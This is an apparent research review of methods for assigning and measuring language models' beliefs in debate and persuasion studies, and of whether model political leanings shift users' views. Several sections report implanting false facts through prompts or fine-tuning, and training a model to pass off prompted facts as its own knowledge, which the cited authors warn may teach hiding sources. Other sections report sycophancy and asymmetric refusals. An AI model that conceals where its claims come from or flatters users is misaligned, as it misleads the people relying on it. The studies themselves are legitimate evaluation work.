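Carro and colleagues checked how often a judge's first answer to the specific question matched its general belief. When the system prompt assigned that belief, the models' answers matched it 87.0% of the time (90.7% for grounded judges and 83.3% for erroneous ones). People's answers matched their own general beliefs 67.3% of the time. Assigning a belief worked, but it made the models' answers more consistent with that belief than people's answers are with theirs.

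An average match of 50% would mean that the assignment had no effect. If a model ignores the assigned beliefs and answers 80% of the questions correctly, its answers will match true assigned beliefs 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time, which averages 50%. The average would be the same at any level of accuracy.

The researchers also tried activation capping on three small open models. Capping alone gave an average match of only 58.0%, and most of the effect came from one model. The table shows how often each model was correct before the debate:

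| Model | No assignment | Capped towards grounded | Capped towards erroneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 71.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 67.2% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 61.5% | 23.1% |

The Llama judges that were supposed to be wrong were correct about two-thirds of the time. Capping had a large effect in Gemma, but even the personas meant to make it grounded lowered its accuracy by 11 points, so the intervention probably also damaged its knowledge.

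The choice of personas may explain the weak effect on Llama and Qwen. The grounded personas included a physicist and an astronomer, while the erroneous ones included a person with a fear of flying and a peace activist. Someone who fears flying has no particular reason to doubt that quantum computers exist. Stating the belief in the system prompt worked much better, with an average match of 76.3% in the same three models. Adding a demographic persona and capping raised the average to 79.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

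### Did the assignment change the results?

This table shows the accuracy of the five large commercial models before and after a debate, first without an assigned belief and then with one in the system prompt. The p-values are for the overall change and are corrected for multiple tests.

| Judge | No assignment | p | Grounded | Erroneous | p, both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4% | 0.044 | 86.4 → 99.5% | 16.7 → 5.6% | 1.0 |
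| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0% | 0.068 | 91.4 → 93.4% | 13.1 → 8.1% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8% | 1.0 | 89.9 → 94.9% | 17.7 → 26.8% | 0.022 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3% | 1.0 | 97.0 → 100% | 3.5 → 20.2% | <0.001 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0% | 0.16 | 99.0 → 100% | 6.1 → 7.6% | 1.0 |

When the models had no assigned belief, debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2. When they were assigned one, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, but GPT-5.2 showed almost no overall change because its two groups moved in opposite directions. A researcher who ran only one version would therefore have been wrong about which models debate helps in the other.

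Without an assigned belief, the experiment tests whether debate helps a judge that can already answer most of the questions correctly, whereas with one, it tests whether arguments can overcome the assigned belief. The instructions complicate the second test. The system prompt told judges to answer from the assigned perspective throughout. After the debate, a further prompt showed them their earlier answer and told them to rely only on the assigned belief and the arguments, to ignore their general knowledge, and to change their answer if the reasons were strong enough. A judge that kept a false belief may just have been following instructions, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that part of the mixed results may come from these conflicting instructions.

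The protocol also affected how firmly judges kept their assigned beliefs. After consultancies, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with a false one, which suggests it often deferred to the consultant. In panels of three Sonnet judges, debate lowered the erroneous judges' accuracy from 10.9% to 3.9%. Discussion with the other two judges then raised that to 15.3% and lowered the grounded judges' accuracy from 97.1% to 84.7%. Judges in the minority changed their answers much more often than those in the majority, so judges kept their assigned beliefs better against the debaters than against a panel majority.

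### Judges modelled on particular people

Rahman and colleagues gave their GPT-4o judges much fuller personas in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They based the personas on the study's human judges, who were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The personas included age, gender, education, type of home area and politics, along with beliefs about vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus.

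The human results show why the starting point matters. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Compared with their own first answers, though, both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The gaps differ because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised sceptics' accuracy by 5.

| Judge after a debate | Correct |
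|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

Rahman and colleagues see potential in persona-based judges for supervising advanced models, but the judges are less convincing as stand-ins for people because they made fewer mistakes than the participants they were based on. A model that had really taken on a participant's beliefs should make many of the same mistakes.

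The personas didn't make the models' verdicts on debates more like the participants' verdicts either. Models and participants agreed on 66.1% of claims with personas and 67.9% without. Two judges who were right 70.1% and 78.5% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims if their errors were independent. But in consultancies, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

Carro and colleagues found that judges with assigned beliefs ended up close to human accuracy. They suggest that the two studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs override what the model knows. A persona can change a model's verdicts without replacing its knowledge of the facts, and checking the model's answers before the debate would help reveal this.

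### Beliefs with a strength from 1 to 5

*The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (Bilgin, Sami and colleagues, 2025) puts a list of beliefs, called a belief box, into each model's prompt. Each belief has a strength from 1 ("very low") to 5 ("very high"). The paper tests Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini on 100 multiple-choice knowledge questions and 46 cases from professional ethics, which come closer to contested questions. In one case, an insurance professional sells someone a policy, and the assigned belief is either that this is bad-faith misconduct or that it isn't. The paper calls a belief "aligned" if it matches the winning argument in the dataset, regardless of the model's elicited prior.

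They describe how an argument should change a belief's strength with

$$v' = v + \lambda a$$

where $v$ is the old strength, $v'$ the new one, $a$ the force and direction of the argument, and $\lambda$ the model's open-mindedness, between 0 and 1. If a belief has strength 4, an argument pushes it down by 2, and open-mindedness is 0.5, the new strength is 3. The software doesn't calculate this. The researchers ask the model to reassess its own belief after reading the arguments.

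In this equation, the same argument lowers a strong belief by as much as a weak one. The strong belief just starts further from the point where the model changes its position. People may also discount arguments against beliefs they hold firmly, and the equation doesn't account for that.

Models told to be more open-minded changed their beliefs more often, and GPT-4o-mini rarely changed its beliefs at the two lowest open-mindedness settings. Assigned beliefs and their strengths also affected how well a model resisted opposing views. A model was more persuasive when its belief box contained the claim it argued for, and less persuasive when the box contained the opposite claim. A model tended to change its mind when models with a different belief outnumbered it, and the size of the group affected how much.

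The finding on open-mindedness mainly shows that the models follow instructions. The finding on persuasiveness is more useful because the researchers choose the debater's belief and can vary it while the question stays the same, so a judge's preference for one side can't explain the difference. But a model whose prompt assigns it one belief and tells it to argue for the opposite has conflicting instructions, which could weaken its arguments even if it has no opinion at all. The same advantage might not appear for an opinion the model acquired in training.

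### How deep does an assigned belief go?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways to make a model accept a false claim: stating it in the prompt, editing a small part of the weights, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. They tested whether the claim affected answers to related questions, whether it survived challenges, and whether the model represented it internally like a true one. These tests resemble the criteria philosophers have proposed for belief.

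One of their false facts is that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test generalisation, the researchers asked the model to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at that temperature. To test resistance, they asked the model to criticise a text containing the false fact, or had another model argue against that fact.

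| Method | Affects related answers | Survives challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Stating it in the prompt | Yes | Much less |
| Editing a small part of the weights | Mostly not | No |
| Fine-tuning on documents | Yes | Usually |

In persuasion experiments that assign beliefs in the prompt, the assigned belief may shape every answer before the debate, yet the model may abandon it at the first objection. A researcher could then conclude that the arguments were persuasive when the assignment was weak.

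Fine-tuning doesn't always work either. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, remained brittle. *Believe It or Not* reports that the training documents need to state the claim directly and agree with one another, and that this matters more than whether they look realistic.

The evidence from a model's internals depends on the test. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified both prompted and fine-tuned falsehoods as true. Slocum and colleagues then made the test harder by implanting 20 true and 20 false facts in one model and training probes on some of them. These probes classified most of the remaining false facts as false, missing only some of the most plausible ones, which concerned events around the end of the model's training data.

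Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested whether a model presents a fact from its prompt as its own knowledge. They counted a response only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time. When it acted on a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They then trained the model on documents about false facts, with the matching fact in the prompt for each document. After training on 10,000 facts, the rate for new facts was 86%.

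The trained model gave way more easily under repeated objections than models fine-tuned on a single fact, but it kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, which the single-fact models lost. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a version with rewards for not mentioning the prompt, and they warn that this may only teach a model to hide the source.

Their internal test and the ordinary probes gave different results for prompted facts. They translated the model's intermediate activations into corresponding words, and words like "false" and "wrong" appeared far more often when the original model was prompted with falsehoods than they did in the trained model. The studies used different models and methods, so it remains unclear whether a model that has only been prompted with a claim internally treats it as true.

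Both studies implanted facts, and a moral opinion may behave differently. An implanted opinion may contradict the model's default answer even though it doesn't contradict a known fact. If the pattern for implausible facts also holds for moral opinions, the belief that the teacher should ignore the cheating will probably be fragile in a model that otherwise always says to report it.

### When is assignment good enough?

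An assigned belief is an acceptable substitute for a measured one when the experiment needs a specific starting position and the conclusion doesn't depend on where that position came from. For example, an experiment might test whether a debate protocol can move a judge in both directions. Assignment is also realistic for products whose developers write the model's opinions into the prompt, such as a role-playing character or a practice opponent for debaters.

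Assigning a starting belief can't replace measuring one when the claim concerns the model's own opinions, such as whether it argues better for positions it favours or whether users can persuade it to change its views. A judge assigned a sceptic's persona also doesn't show how real sceptics react, unless a comparison with them supports it.

In either case, the researcher should check the assigned belief before presenting any arguments. After assigning the lenient belief, the researcher could ask the model whether the teacher should report the pupil, and then ask it to advise an invigilator who has seen a student copying. The second question is needed because a model can pass the first by repeating its prompt. Raising a mild objection in a separate conversation would show whether the model abandons the belief too easily for the planned experiment.

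The model also needs to answer the same questions with the opposite belief assigned and with no belief assigned. If it answers "report" nine times out of ten without an assignment and eight times out of ten with the lenient one, the assignment has barely worked, and a "report" after the debate is no evidence of persuasion. On the technology questions, checking answers against the answer key revealed which Llama judges had not adopted their assigned false beliefs. Contested questions have no answer key, so the effect of an assignment can only be checked against the elicited prior.

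## Do a model's own leanings show when it talks with people?

A parent may ask a chatbot whether a teacher should report a pupil for cheating, and come away more in favour of reporting. If the model also answers "report" in neutral runs, its own leaning may have influenced the parent. But the developer may instead have told the model to defend strict rules, or the parent may have sounded strict from the start and grown more certain when the model agreed.

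These explanations predict different patterns. If the model's leaning causes the shift, people should move towards its elicited prior whatever they thought before, even when nobody has told the model what to argue. If the instructions cause the shift, reversing them should reverse it. If the model adapts to each user, strict parents should become stricter and lenient ones more lenient, and the average may not change.

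### Voters and a model that had to give its opinion

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, recorded models' candidate preferences before voters talked with them. Ahead of the 2024 American presidential election, they had 18 models vote 100 times each, with a prompt that allowed only "Donald Trump" or "Joe Biden" as an answer. Sixteen models chose Biden every time, Alpaca chose him 84 times, and Gemini Pro 1.0 chose him 74 times. Several models, including GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude models, refused more than half the time until the researchers set the election in "a virtual world". The models' answers to questions about 45 policy areas, which did not force a choice, also favored Biden. When the researchers asked for the negative effects of a candidate's policies, the models refused 35.6% of the time for Biden and 16.9% for Trump.

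Next, 695 registered voters each discussed the candidates with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges, while 240 others wrote down their own thoughts on political questions. Participants divided 100 points between Biden and Trump before and after. Those who talked with a model gave Biden an average of 50.8 points before the conversation and 52.4 after. Their gain exceeded the writing group's by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

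The abstract gives a more striking figure, a rise in Biden's lead from 0.7% to 4.6%. For this figure, anyone who gives a candidate more than 50 points counts as a full vote, so a person who moves from 50 to 51 adds a whole vote to the lead. Nearly all of the rise comes from about 16 of the 66 undecided participants, who ended up leaning towards Biden, and about 13 of the 312 Trump supporters, who stopped leaning towards Trump.

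Adaptation to the user doesn't explain this shift well. The models favoured Biden even when they talked with Trump supporters, though more strongly when they talked with Biden supporters. Trump supporters raised their allocation to Biden from 8.1 to 10.6 points, while Biden supporters stayed at 93.1. A model that agreed with everyone should have strengthened each group's support for its own candidate.

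The instructions are harder to rule out as an explanation. Potter and colleagues didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, but their system prompt required every reply to include the model's "own subjective thoughts" on the candidates' policies, and told the model not to reveal this. Few chatbots would volunteer an opinion of Biden in every reply. The voters therefore moved towards a preference that the model had to express, and that might not have shown in an ordinary conversation.

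### Measuring ideology issue by issue

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* comes closer to ordinary use. In its revised version, the researchers told each of 43 models to pretend to be an American voter and answer 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 people. They placed models and people on the same left–right scale, where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model scored below zero. GPT-4o was to the left of the average strong Democrat, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was close to the average weak Democrat.

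A model's overall score can misrepresent its position on a single issue. Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. A researcher who relied on its overall score would incorrectly predict the direction in which it would move people's views on policing. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican.

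Much of the leaning seems to come from instruction tuning. Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored near the centre before tuning, as did Llama 3.1 70B on one of two surveys, and all three scored close to strong Democrats afterwards. Potter and colleagues found a shift in the same direction in Mixtral, which cast 53 of 100 votes for Trump before tuning and none after.

The researchers tested how much the scores depended on the role-play used to produce them. They reworded the voter instruction in three ways, removed it, or told the model to answer "as an LLM". They then compared the new answers with the original ones on 92 questions from the 2022 and 2024 surveys, counting refusals and unclear replies as a third answer.

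| Change to the prompt | Average kappa, 33 models | Average kappa, full set | Usable comparisons, full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter instruction reworded | 0.77 | 0.67 | 87% |
| Voter instruction dropped | 0.72 | 0.62 | 81% |
| Answer "as an LLM" | 0.62 | 0.53 | 74% |

The 33 models all took a side on at least half of the questions under every prompt. Some were very stable (GPT-4o averaged 0.96 across the rewordings), while Falcon 3 averaged 0.52. The paper describes the positions as "essentially invariant" to the choice of verb in the instruction, which is too strong, because a kappa of 0.77 means that about one answer in nine changed for a model that supports and opposes equally often. That is probably stable enough for an overall score, but less so for a score on one issue, which may be based on only four to eight questions.

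For its persuasion experiment, the paper chose models that were the most liberal or conservative on a topic, and it names ten of them as examples. Four of the ten (Phi 4, GLM 5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nemotron 3 120B) are left out of the first column because they took a side too rarely. Without the instruction to pretend to be a voter, which an ordinary chat doesn't include, GLM 5 Turbo had no usable comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro had them on only 2% of the questions.

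The researchers checked whether leanings appear in answers to real users' questions. They took 1,019 political conversations between Americans and older GPT models, put the users' questions to five newer models, and had three judge models label the answers as liberal, conservative or neutral. Most answers from every model were neutral, but liberal answers always outnumbered conservative ones, by 6.3 percentage points for the original GPT answers and by 23.5 for Mistral Large 3. A model's survey ranking did not predict its ranking in conversation well. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was one of the most conservative models on the voter questions, but here it gave 17.6% liberal answers and 2.8% conservative ones.

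The labels are fairly rough, since the judges' average pairwise kappa was only 0.38. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral each supplied both a judge and some of the answers, contrary to the paper's claim that the judges came from companies with no model among those tested.

### Did people move towards the measured side?

In the persuasion experiment, 1,523 Americans said whether they supported or opposed four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, they were randomly assigned either to answer directly or to chat with a model for three minutes first. The model was either one that had scored as liberal or conservative on that topic or a neutral one told to present both sides. In half of the conditions with a leaning model, the model was told to argue for the side it had scored on. In the other half, it was told only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

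An odds ratio above 1 means participants tended to end up on the model's measured side, and a ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Comparison | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations with a leaning model | 1.48 (1.28–1.72) | +3.5 points |
| Natural conversations only | 0.98 (0.82–1.17) | −0.2 points |
| Told to argue, compared with natural | 3.36 (2.46–4.61) | +10.6 points |

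The abstract leads with the 3.5 points and accurately describes them as a shift towards the model's measured position, but the instructions account for the whole shift. When the models behaved naturally, the direction of influence did not follow their measured ideology. The interval also excludes 1.56, roughly the smallest effect the researchers had declared meaningful before collecting data.

The natural comparison doesn't seem to have missed a leftward effect common to both groups of models. Such an effect was possible because most models lean left, so even the "conservative" ones could have pushed people leftwards. But compared with participants who had no conversation or a balanced one, those who talked naturally with a conservative-leaning model had an odds ratio of 0.97 for taking the conservative side, and those who talked naturally with a liberal-leaning model had an odds ratio of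 0.99, both close to 1.

The researchers always told a model to argue for the side it leaned toward when measured, so the conversations with instructions can't show whether the leaning itself helped. To test that, they would also have had to tell liberal-leaning models to argue the conservative side and conservative-leaning models to argue the liberal side.

The result for natural conversations has several possible explanations. People's opinions may be hard to change in three minutes, and participants typed nothing in 391 conversations, although excluding those changes the result little. The leaning measured through role-play may not have appeared in the chats. Or the models may have agreed with each participant, which would reinforce opinions on both sides and leave the average unchanged. The researchers argue against this sycophancy explanation, noting that participants hadn't told the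 model their position beforehand. But participants could reveal it during the chat, and the study didn't record their opinion of the proposal before the conversation, so it can't show whether the two sides moved further apart.

### One model told to argue both sides

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, did find a shift after conversations in which the model had no assigned stance. They recruited 616 people in Britain and asked them to rate how far feminism had gone, from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Most participants then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The model either had no assigned stance or was instructed to maintain one of the two sides, without being told to persuade. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views.

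| GPT-4o's assigned stance | Shift compared with control | Brought in new evidence | Addressed the user's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 98% | 84.8% |
| None | −0.37 | 73% | 74.4% |
| Too far | +0.38 | 88% | 51.8% |

Frantzi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o leans towards "not far enough" and persuades best when its assigned stance matches that leaning. The leaning is plausible, but there is less support for the claim that matching it makes the model more persuasive. Compared with conversations where GPT-4o had no assigned stance, instructing it to argue "not far enough" moved people a further 0.59 points in that direction, and instructing it to argue "too far" moved them 0.75 points the other way. The difference between these two effects is small relative to their margins of error. The whole pattern would also appear if GPT-4o exerted a constant pull towards "not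 far enough" and the instructions worked about equally well in either direction.

GPT-4o argued differently for the two sides. When users disagreed with its assigned stance, it addressed their reasons in 82.7% of conversations if it was defending "not far enough" and in 24.5% if it was defending "too far". It also hedged and changed the subject more often when defending "too far". This fits the idea that a model argues worse against its own leaning, although the shifts in opinion don't clearly show that this made it less persuasive.

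However, the researchers never asked GPT-4o for its opinion of feminism. They inferred its baseline from the shift in the condition without a stance, which is the same shift the baseline is supposed to explain. People may instead have moved because there are more familiar arguments for "not far enough", or because they gave the more socially approved answer after discussing feminism with someone. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. If they had asked GPT-4o neutrally, many times, they could at least have checked whether it favours the side people moved towards. A second topic, on which its prior favours the less approved answer, would help to separate the effect of the prior from that of social approval.

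Sycophancy does not explain the results well. A second model labelled 98.2% of the conversations without a stance as sycophantic, meaning that GPT-4o reinforced the user's view and avoided any real challenge to it. If sycophancy had driven the changes in opinion, users on both sides should have become firmer in their views. Instead, the average opinion moved in one direction, and people who had initially disagreed with "not far enough" moved more.

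Sycophantic conversations also changed opinions no more than others did (−0.05 points, standard error 0.25). This is weak evidence, because so few conversations counted as non-sycophantic and the margin of error does not rule out an effect as large as the 0.37-point shift. But people in sycophantic conversations felt that GPT-4o agreed with them more and found it more persuasive.

It isn't clear why natural conversation moved people in this study and not in the American experiment. The conversations here were three times as long. The researchers also used a finer scale and knew each person's starting opinion, so they could detect smaller shifts. The topic may also matter, but neither study tested the other's topic.

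### When the model moves towards the person

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, tracked both sides of the conversation. They asked 266 Americans for their opinion on one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. GPT-4o then argued the opposite for at least ten minutes. In one group, GPT-4o had the participant's background and initial opinion. A control group instead read a single opposing statement and could search the web.

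The table shows the average change on a five-point scale, ignoring its direction.

| Condition | Person's change | GPT-4o's change |
|---|---|---|
| Static statement | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with personal information | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People's answers changed almost as much after a static statement as after a debate, so the conversation itself added little. In 133 of 166 debates, the person and GPT-4o moved closer together without either crossing to the other side, and GPT-4o moved more than the person in 89 of these. When a classifier was used to track the debates message by message, personal stories from participants were the most likely to come before a change of stance on either side.

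According to the paper's abstract, personal information amplified the changes on both sides, but the averages give this little support. The people in the two chatbot groups differed by only 0.06 points, and a simple comparison suggests that the difference of 0.29 for GPT-4o could be due to chance.

Jiang and colleagues see GPT-4o's movement towards users as a risk of "over-alignment". But they assigned its starting position and never recorded which side it would have favoured without one. Suppose GPT-4o favoured GPS trackers in neutral runs but was assigned to argue against them with a parent who liked them. A drift towards the parent could then be a return to its prior. It could also happen because instructions lose their influence over a long conversation, as with models that face arguments from other models. Eliciting a prior for each of the 50 topics would help to distinguish these explanations,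 because where the assigned side matches the prior, movement towards the participant can't be a return to the model's own view.

### Which designs can separate the explanations?

| Study | Natural conversation | Same model told to argue each side, whatever the user thinks | User's opinion recorded first | Model's prior elicited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potter and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
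| *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |

The voice study has the best design for separating the effect of instructions from that of adaptation, because it varied the model's side independently of the user's. Its only gap is that it didn't elicit the model's prior, which is needed to attribute the remaining shift to the model's leaning. Adding that measurement would require several topics or models, since one prior on one topic can match the direction of a shift by chance.

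None of the four studies compares an elicited prior with the stance expressed in the conversation as predictors of the same shifts. Potter and colleagues come closest, but Claude 3, Llama 3 and GPT-4 had all voted for Biden 100 times out of 100. These votes correctly predicted the direction of the average shift, but because they were identical, they could not be used to predict which model would have the largest effect.

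The stance the models expressed varied. Claude 3 Opus, itself one of the three models, scored how strongly each model's replies favoured either candidate. Undecided voters tended to shift further towards Biden when the replies favoured him more strongly (a coefficient of −0.369 on a scale where negative scores favour Biden, p = 0.002). Llama 3 favoured him most and moved this group from 50 to 57 points. Supporters of either candidate showed no reliable relation between the replies' stance and their own shifts. GPT-4 favoured Biden least but had the largest estimated effect compared with the writing group, though the differences between the models' effects were within the margin of error.

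The expressed stance was the more informative measure for undecided voters, but it may partly reflect the voters themselves. Someone who is already warming to Biden may ask friendlier questions about him, receive more favourable replies, and end up supporting him for reasons that have little to do with the model. An elicited prior avoids this problem because the researcher records it before the conversation starts. In the American policy experiment, though, the elicited prior didn't predict people's views after natural conversations.

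## How should later behaviour be compared with the baseline?

Suppose a model answers "report the pupil" in 80% of neutral runs and "ignore" in the rest. A researcher asks it once, shows it a text and asks again. Even if the text has no effect, the two answers will differ 32% of the time, because "report" then "ignore" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, and so does the reverse. Over 100 such questions, the researcher would wrongly count about 32 changed opinions.

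### Changes that happen by chance

Asking the question several times reduces these false changes. If the baseline is the most frequent of five answers, it is "report" 94.2% of the time. A single later answer disagrees with it in 0.942 × 0.2 + 0.058 × 0.8 ≈ 23% of cases. If the later measurement is also the most frequent of five answers, the two measurements disagree in 2 × 0.942 × 0.058 ≈ 11% of cases.

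| Share of runs with the model's usual answer | One answer before, one after | Majority of five before, one after | Majority of five before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 48% | 46% | 43% |
| 80% | 32% | 23% | 11% |
| 90% | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 95% | 10% | 5% | 0.2% |

Majorities help little when the model is close to evenly split, and they also hide real changes. If an argument lowers the share of "report" answers from 95% to 70%, the majority of five answers changes in only about 16% of cases. Keeping the full counts and comparing the shares is better.

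Ratings have a similar problem. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* records agreement from 0 to 100 and counts a later change as positive if it goes against the side of the first rating. A model that rates a claim 45 or 65 with equal probability, whatever it has read, will average 55 on its second rating. Whether the first rating was 45 or 65, that counts as 10 points of movement against the initial side, so the model appears to move by 10 points on average when nothing has influenced it. GPT-5's reported shifts of 27 to 36 points are probably too large to come from this effect alone, but the effect could account for much of GPT-OSS-120B's 8.6-point shift if that model's ratings vary a lot.

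### The control arm

To measure these false changes, the researcher can run a control arm, in which the model reads an irrelevant text of the same length and then answers the same question. Let $q$ be the share of answers on the side that the essay argues for. The estimated effect of the essay is the change under argument minus the change in the control:

$$\text{effect} = (q_{\text{essay}} - q_{\text{baseline}}) - (q_{\text{control}} - q_{\text{baseline}})$$

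If 20% of the answers are "ignore" at baseline, 25% after the irrelevant text and 55% after an essay for leniency, the essay's effect is the 35-point rise after the essay minus the 5-point rise after the irrelevant text, or 30 percentage points.

The baseline cancels out of this formula, so the effect is the essay share minus the control share. The researcher still needs the baseline to tell which essays argue against the model's initial stance and which questions the model was undecided about.

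The formula works because it accounts for the direction of change. Subtracting the proportion of *changed answers* in the control from the proportion under argument gives misleading results. If the share of "report" answers falls from 80% to 50%, a single later answer differs from a single earlier one 50% of the time, compared with 32% in the control, so the difference is only 18 points although the share fell by 30. If a model starts out evenly split, both proportions are 50% however strong the argument is, so this method would never detect an effect.

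*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a control can correct. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution, and then rated Putin. In some runs the researchers ordered it to write a particular essay, and in others they told it that it could choose but that one kind would be more useful. The ratings below are in standard deviations from the overall average.

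| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice | Difference | Difference minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 | +0.395 | +0.290 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 | +0.105 | – |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 | −0.168 | −0.273 |

The offer of a choice slightly raised the ratings even after the control essays, which had nothing to do with Putin. With that rise subtracted, the offer strengthened the effects of the favourable and unfavourable essays about equally. Without the subtraction, it seems to matter more than twice as much for the favourable essays.

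Conversations between models need a control too, because opinions can drift without anyone campaigning. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, simulated networks of language-model agents that read one another's opinions and revised their own while two campaigners argued for and against a claim. They compared each campaign with a matching run without campaigners. Drift varied considerably across their eight claims, and on some it made up a sizeable part of the campaign's apparent effect. Opinions also consistently became less diverse in the runs without campaigners, so growing agreement alone does not show that a campaign succeeded.

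Experiments on larger models still need a control. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether models stay consistent as the context gets longer. They used multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so a changed answer can't be a corrected mistake. They found that model size alone did not improve consistency.

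The control has to use the same questions as the argument. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, GPT-5 changed its stance in 54.7% of cases after debates about safety requests and moral dilemmas, but in only 1.7% after online research on political survey questions. The 1.7% suggests that its answers to the political questions hardly varied by chance. Subtracting it from 54.7% to correct for chance variation would assume that GPT-5 was equally steady on both sets of questions.

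With human targets, the control can be a conversation about something else. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had some participants rate a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" before and after discussing an unrelated one, such as whether dogs are better than cats. This control matters because they chose the persuader's side based on each person's first rating. As with the model whose ratings vary between 45 and 65, random variation in that first rating would look like movement towards the persuader, but it would also do so in the control conversations.

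### Percentage points or log-odds?

A model that already gives one answer in 95% of its runs can move only 5 percentage points further in that direction. This ceiling effect makes arguments for a side the model already favours look weak. Log-odds (the logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$) have no such limit.

| Move | Percentage points | Odds | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.41 |
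| 90% to 95% | 5 | 9 to 19 | 0.75 |

The first move is twice as large in percentage points, but the second is almost twice as large in log-odds. A researcher could therefore conclude from the same data that essays affect undecided models more than committed ones, or less, depending on the scale.

The log-odds scale suits comparisons between questions with different baselines. If an essay multiplies the odds of an answer by 1.5, it adds 10 points at a baseline of 50% but only 3 at 90%, although its effect in log-odds is the same. Percentage points are better for describing consequences, since they measure how many more users out of 100 would receive a different answer.

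Log-odds exaggerate small differences near the ends of the scale. With 20 runs, changing one answer is enough to move the result from 90% to 95%, and at 20 out of 20 the log-odds are infinite. A common fix is to add half an answer to the count on each side, but the result then depends on the number of runs. Ten unanimous answers give log-odds of 3.0, while twenty give 3.7. A statistical model fitted to all the questions together handles these extreme cases better.

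Agreement scales raise the same issue. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas with a seven-point scale, then presented arguments for positions at various distances from each model's own. When the argued position was one or two points away, the average rating moved 30–50% of the way there. At four points or more, it moved only 7–24% of the way. But a smaller share of a longer distance can be the same movement in points, since 30–50% of two points is 0.6 to 1.0 and 7–24% of five points is 0.35 to 1.2. Wang and Koch's other measure better supports their conclusion that models resist distant positions. Beyond four points, the models gave almost no additional probability to the exact position argued for.

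### What remains after filtering for stable answers

Researchers often keep only the questions on which the model gave the same answer every time, hoping to exclude changes due to chance. But a model that answers "report" 80% of the time will give that answer in all five of five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). At the usual 95% confidence level, five identical answers are compatible with a model that gives the other answer up to 45% of the time. With 20 identical answers, the limit is 14%.

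Suppose a researcher starts with 100 questions. The model always gives the same answer to 50 of them, and its answers to the rest split 80 to 20. The filter keeps the first 50 and about 16 of the others, so the model's answers vary on about a quarter of the "stable" questions. If the researcher asks each retained question once more without any argument, about 5% of the answers will differ from the baseline. All of these changes will be away from the recorded stance, because the baseline answers to each retained question were unanimous.

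The retained set also over-represents easy questions, as in Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates. An estimate from such a set measures how far arguments move a model on questions that are clear to it, and probably understates how far they would move it on the dropped questions.

A researcher who needs firm stances can still select questions that produce them, but should use one set of runs to choose the questions and a fresh set to measure the baseline. The fresh runs will include some dissenting answers, which makes the baseline fairer. It also helps to run the experiment on a sample of the discarded questions and report those results separately.

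### When and where to ask

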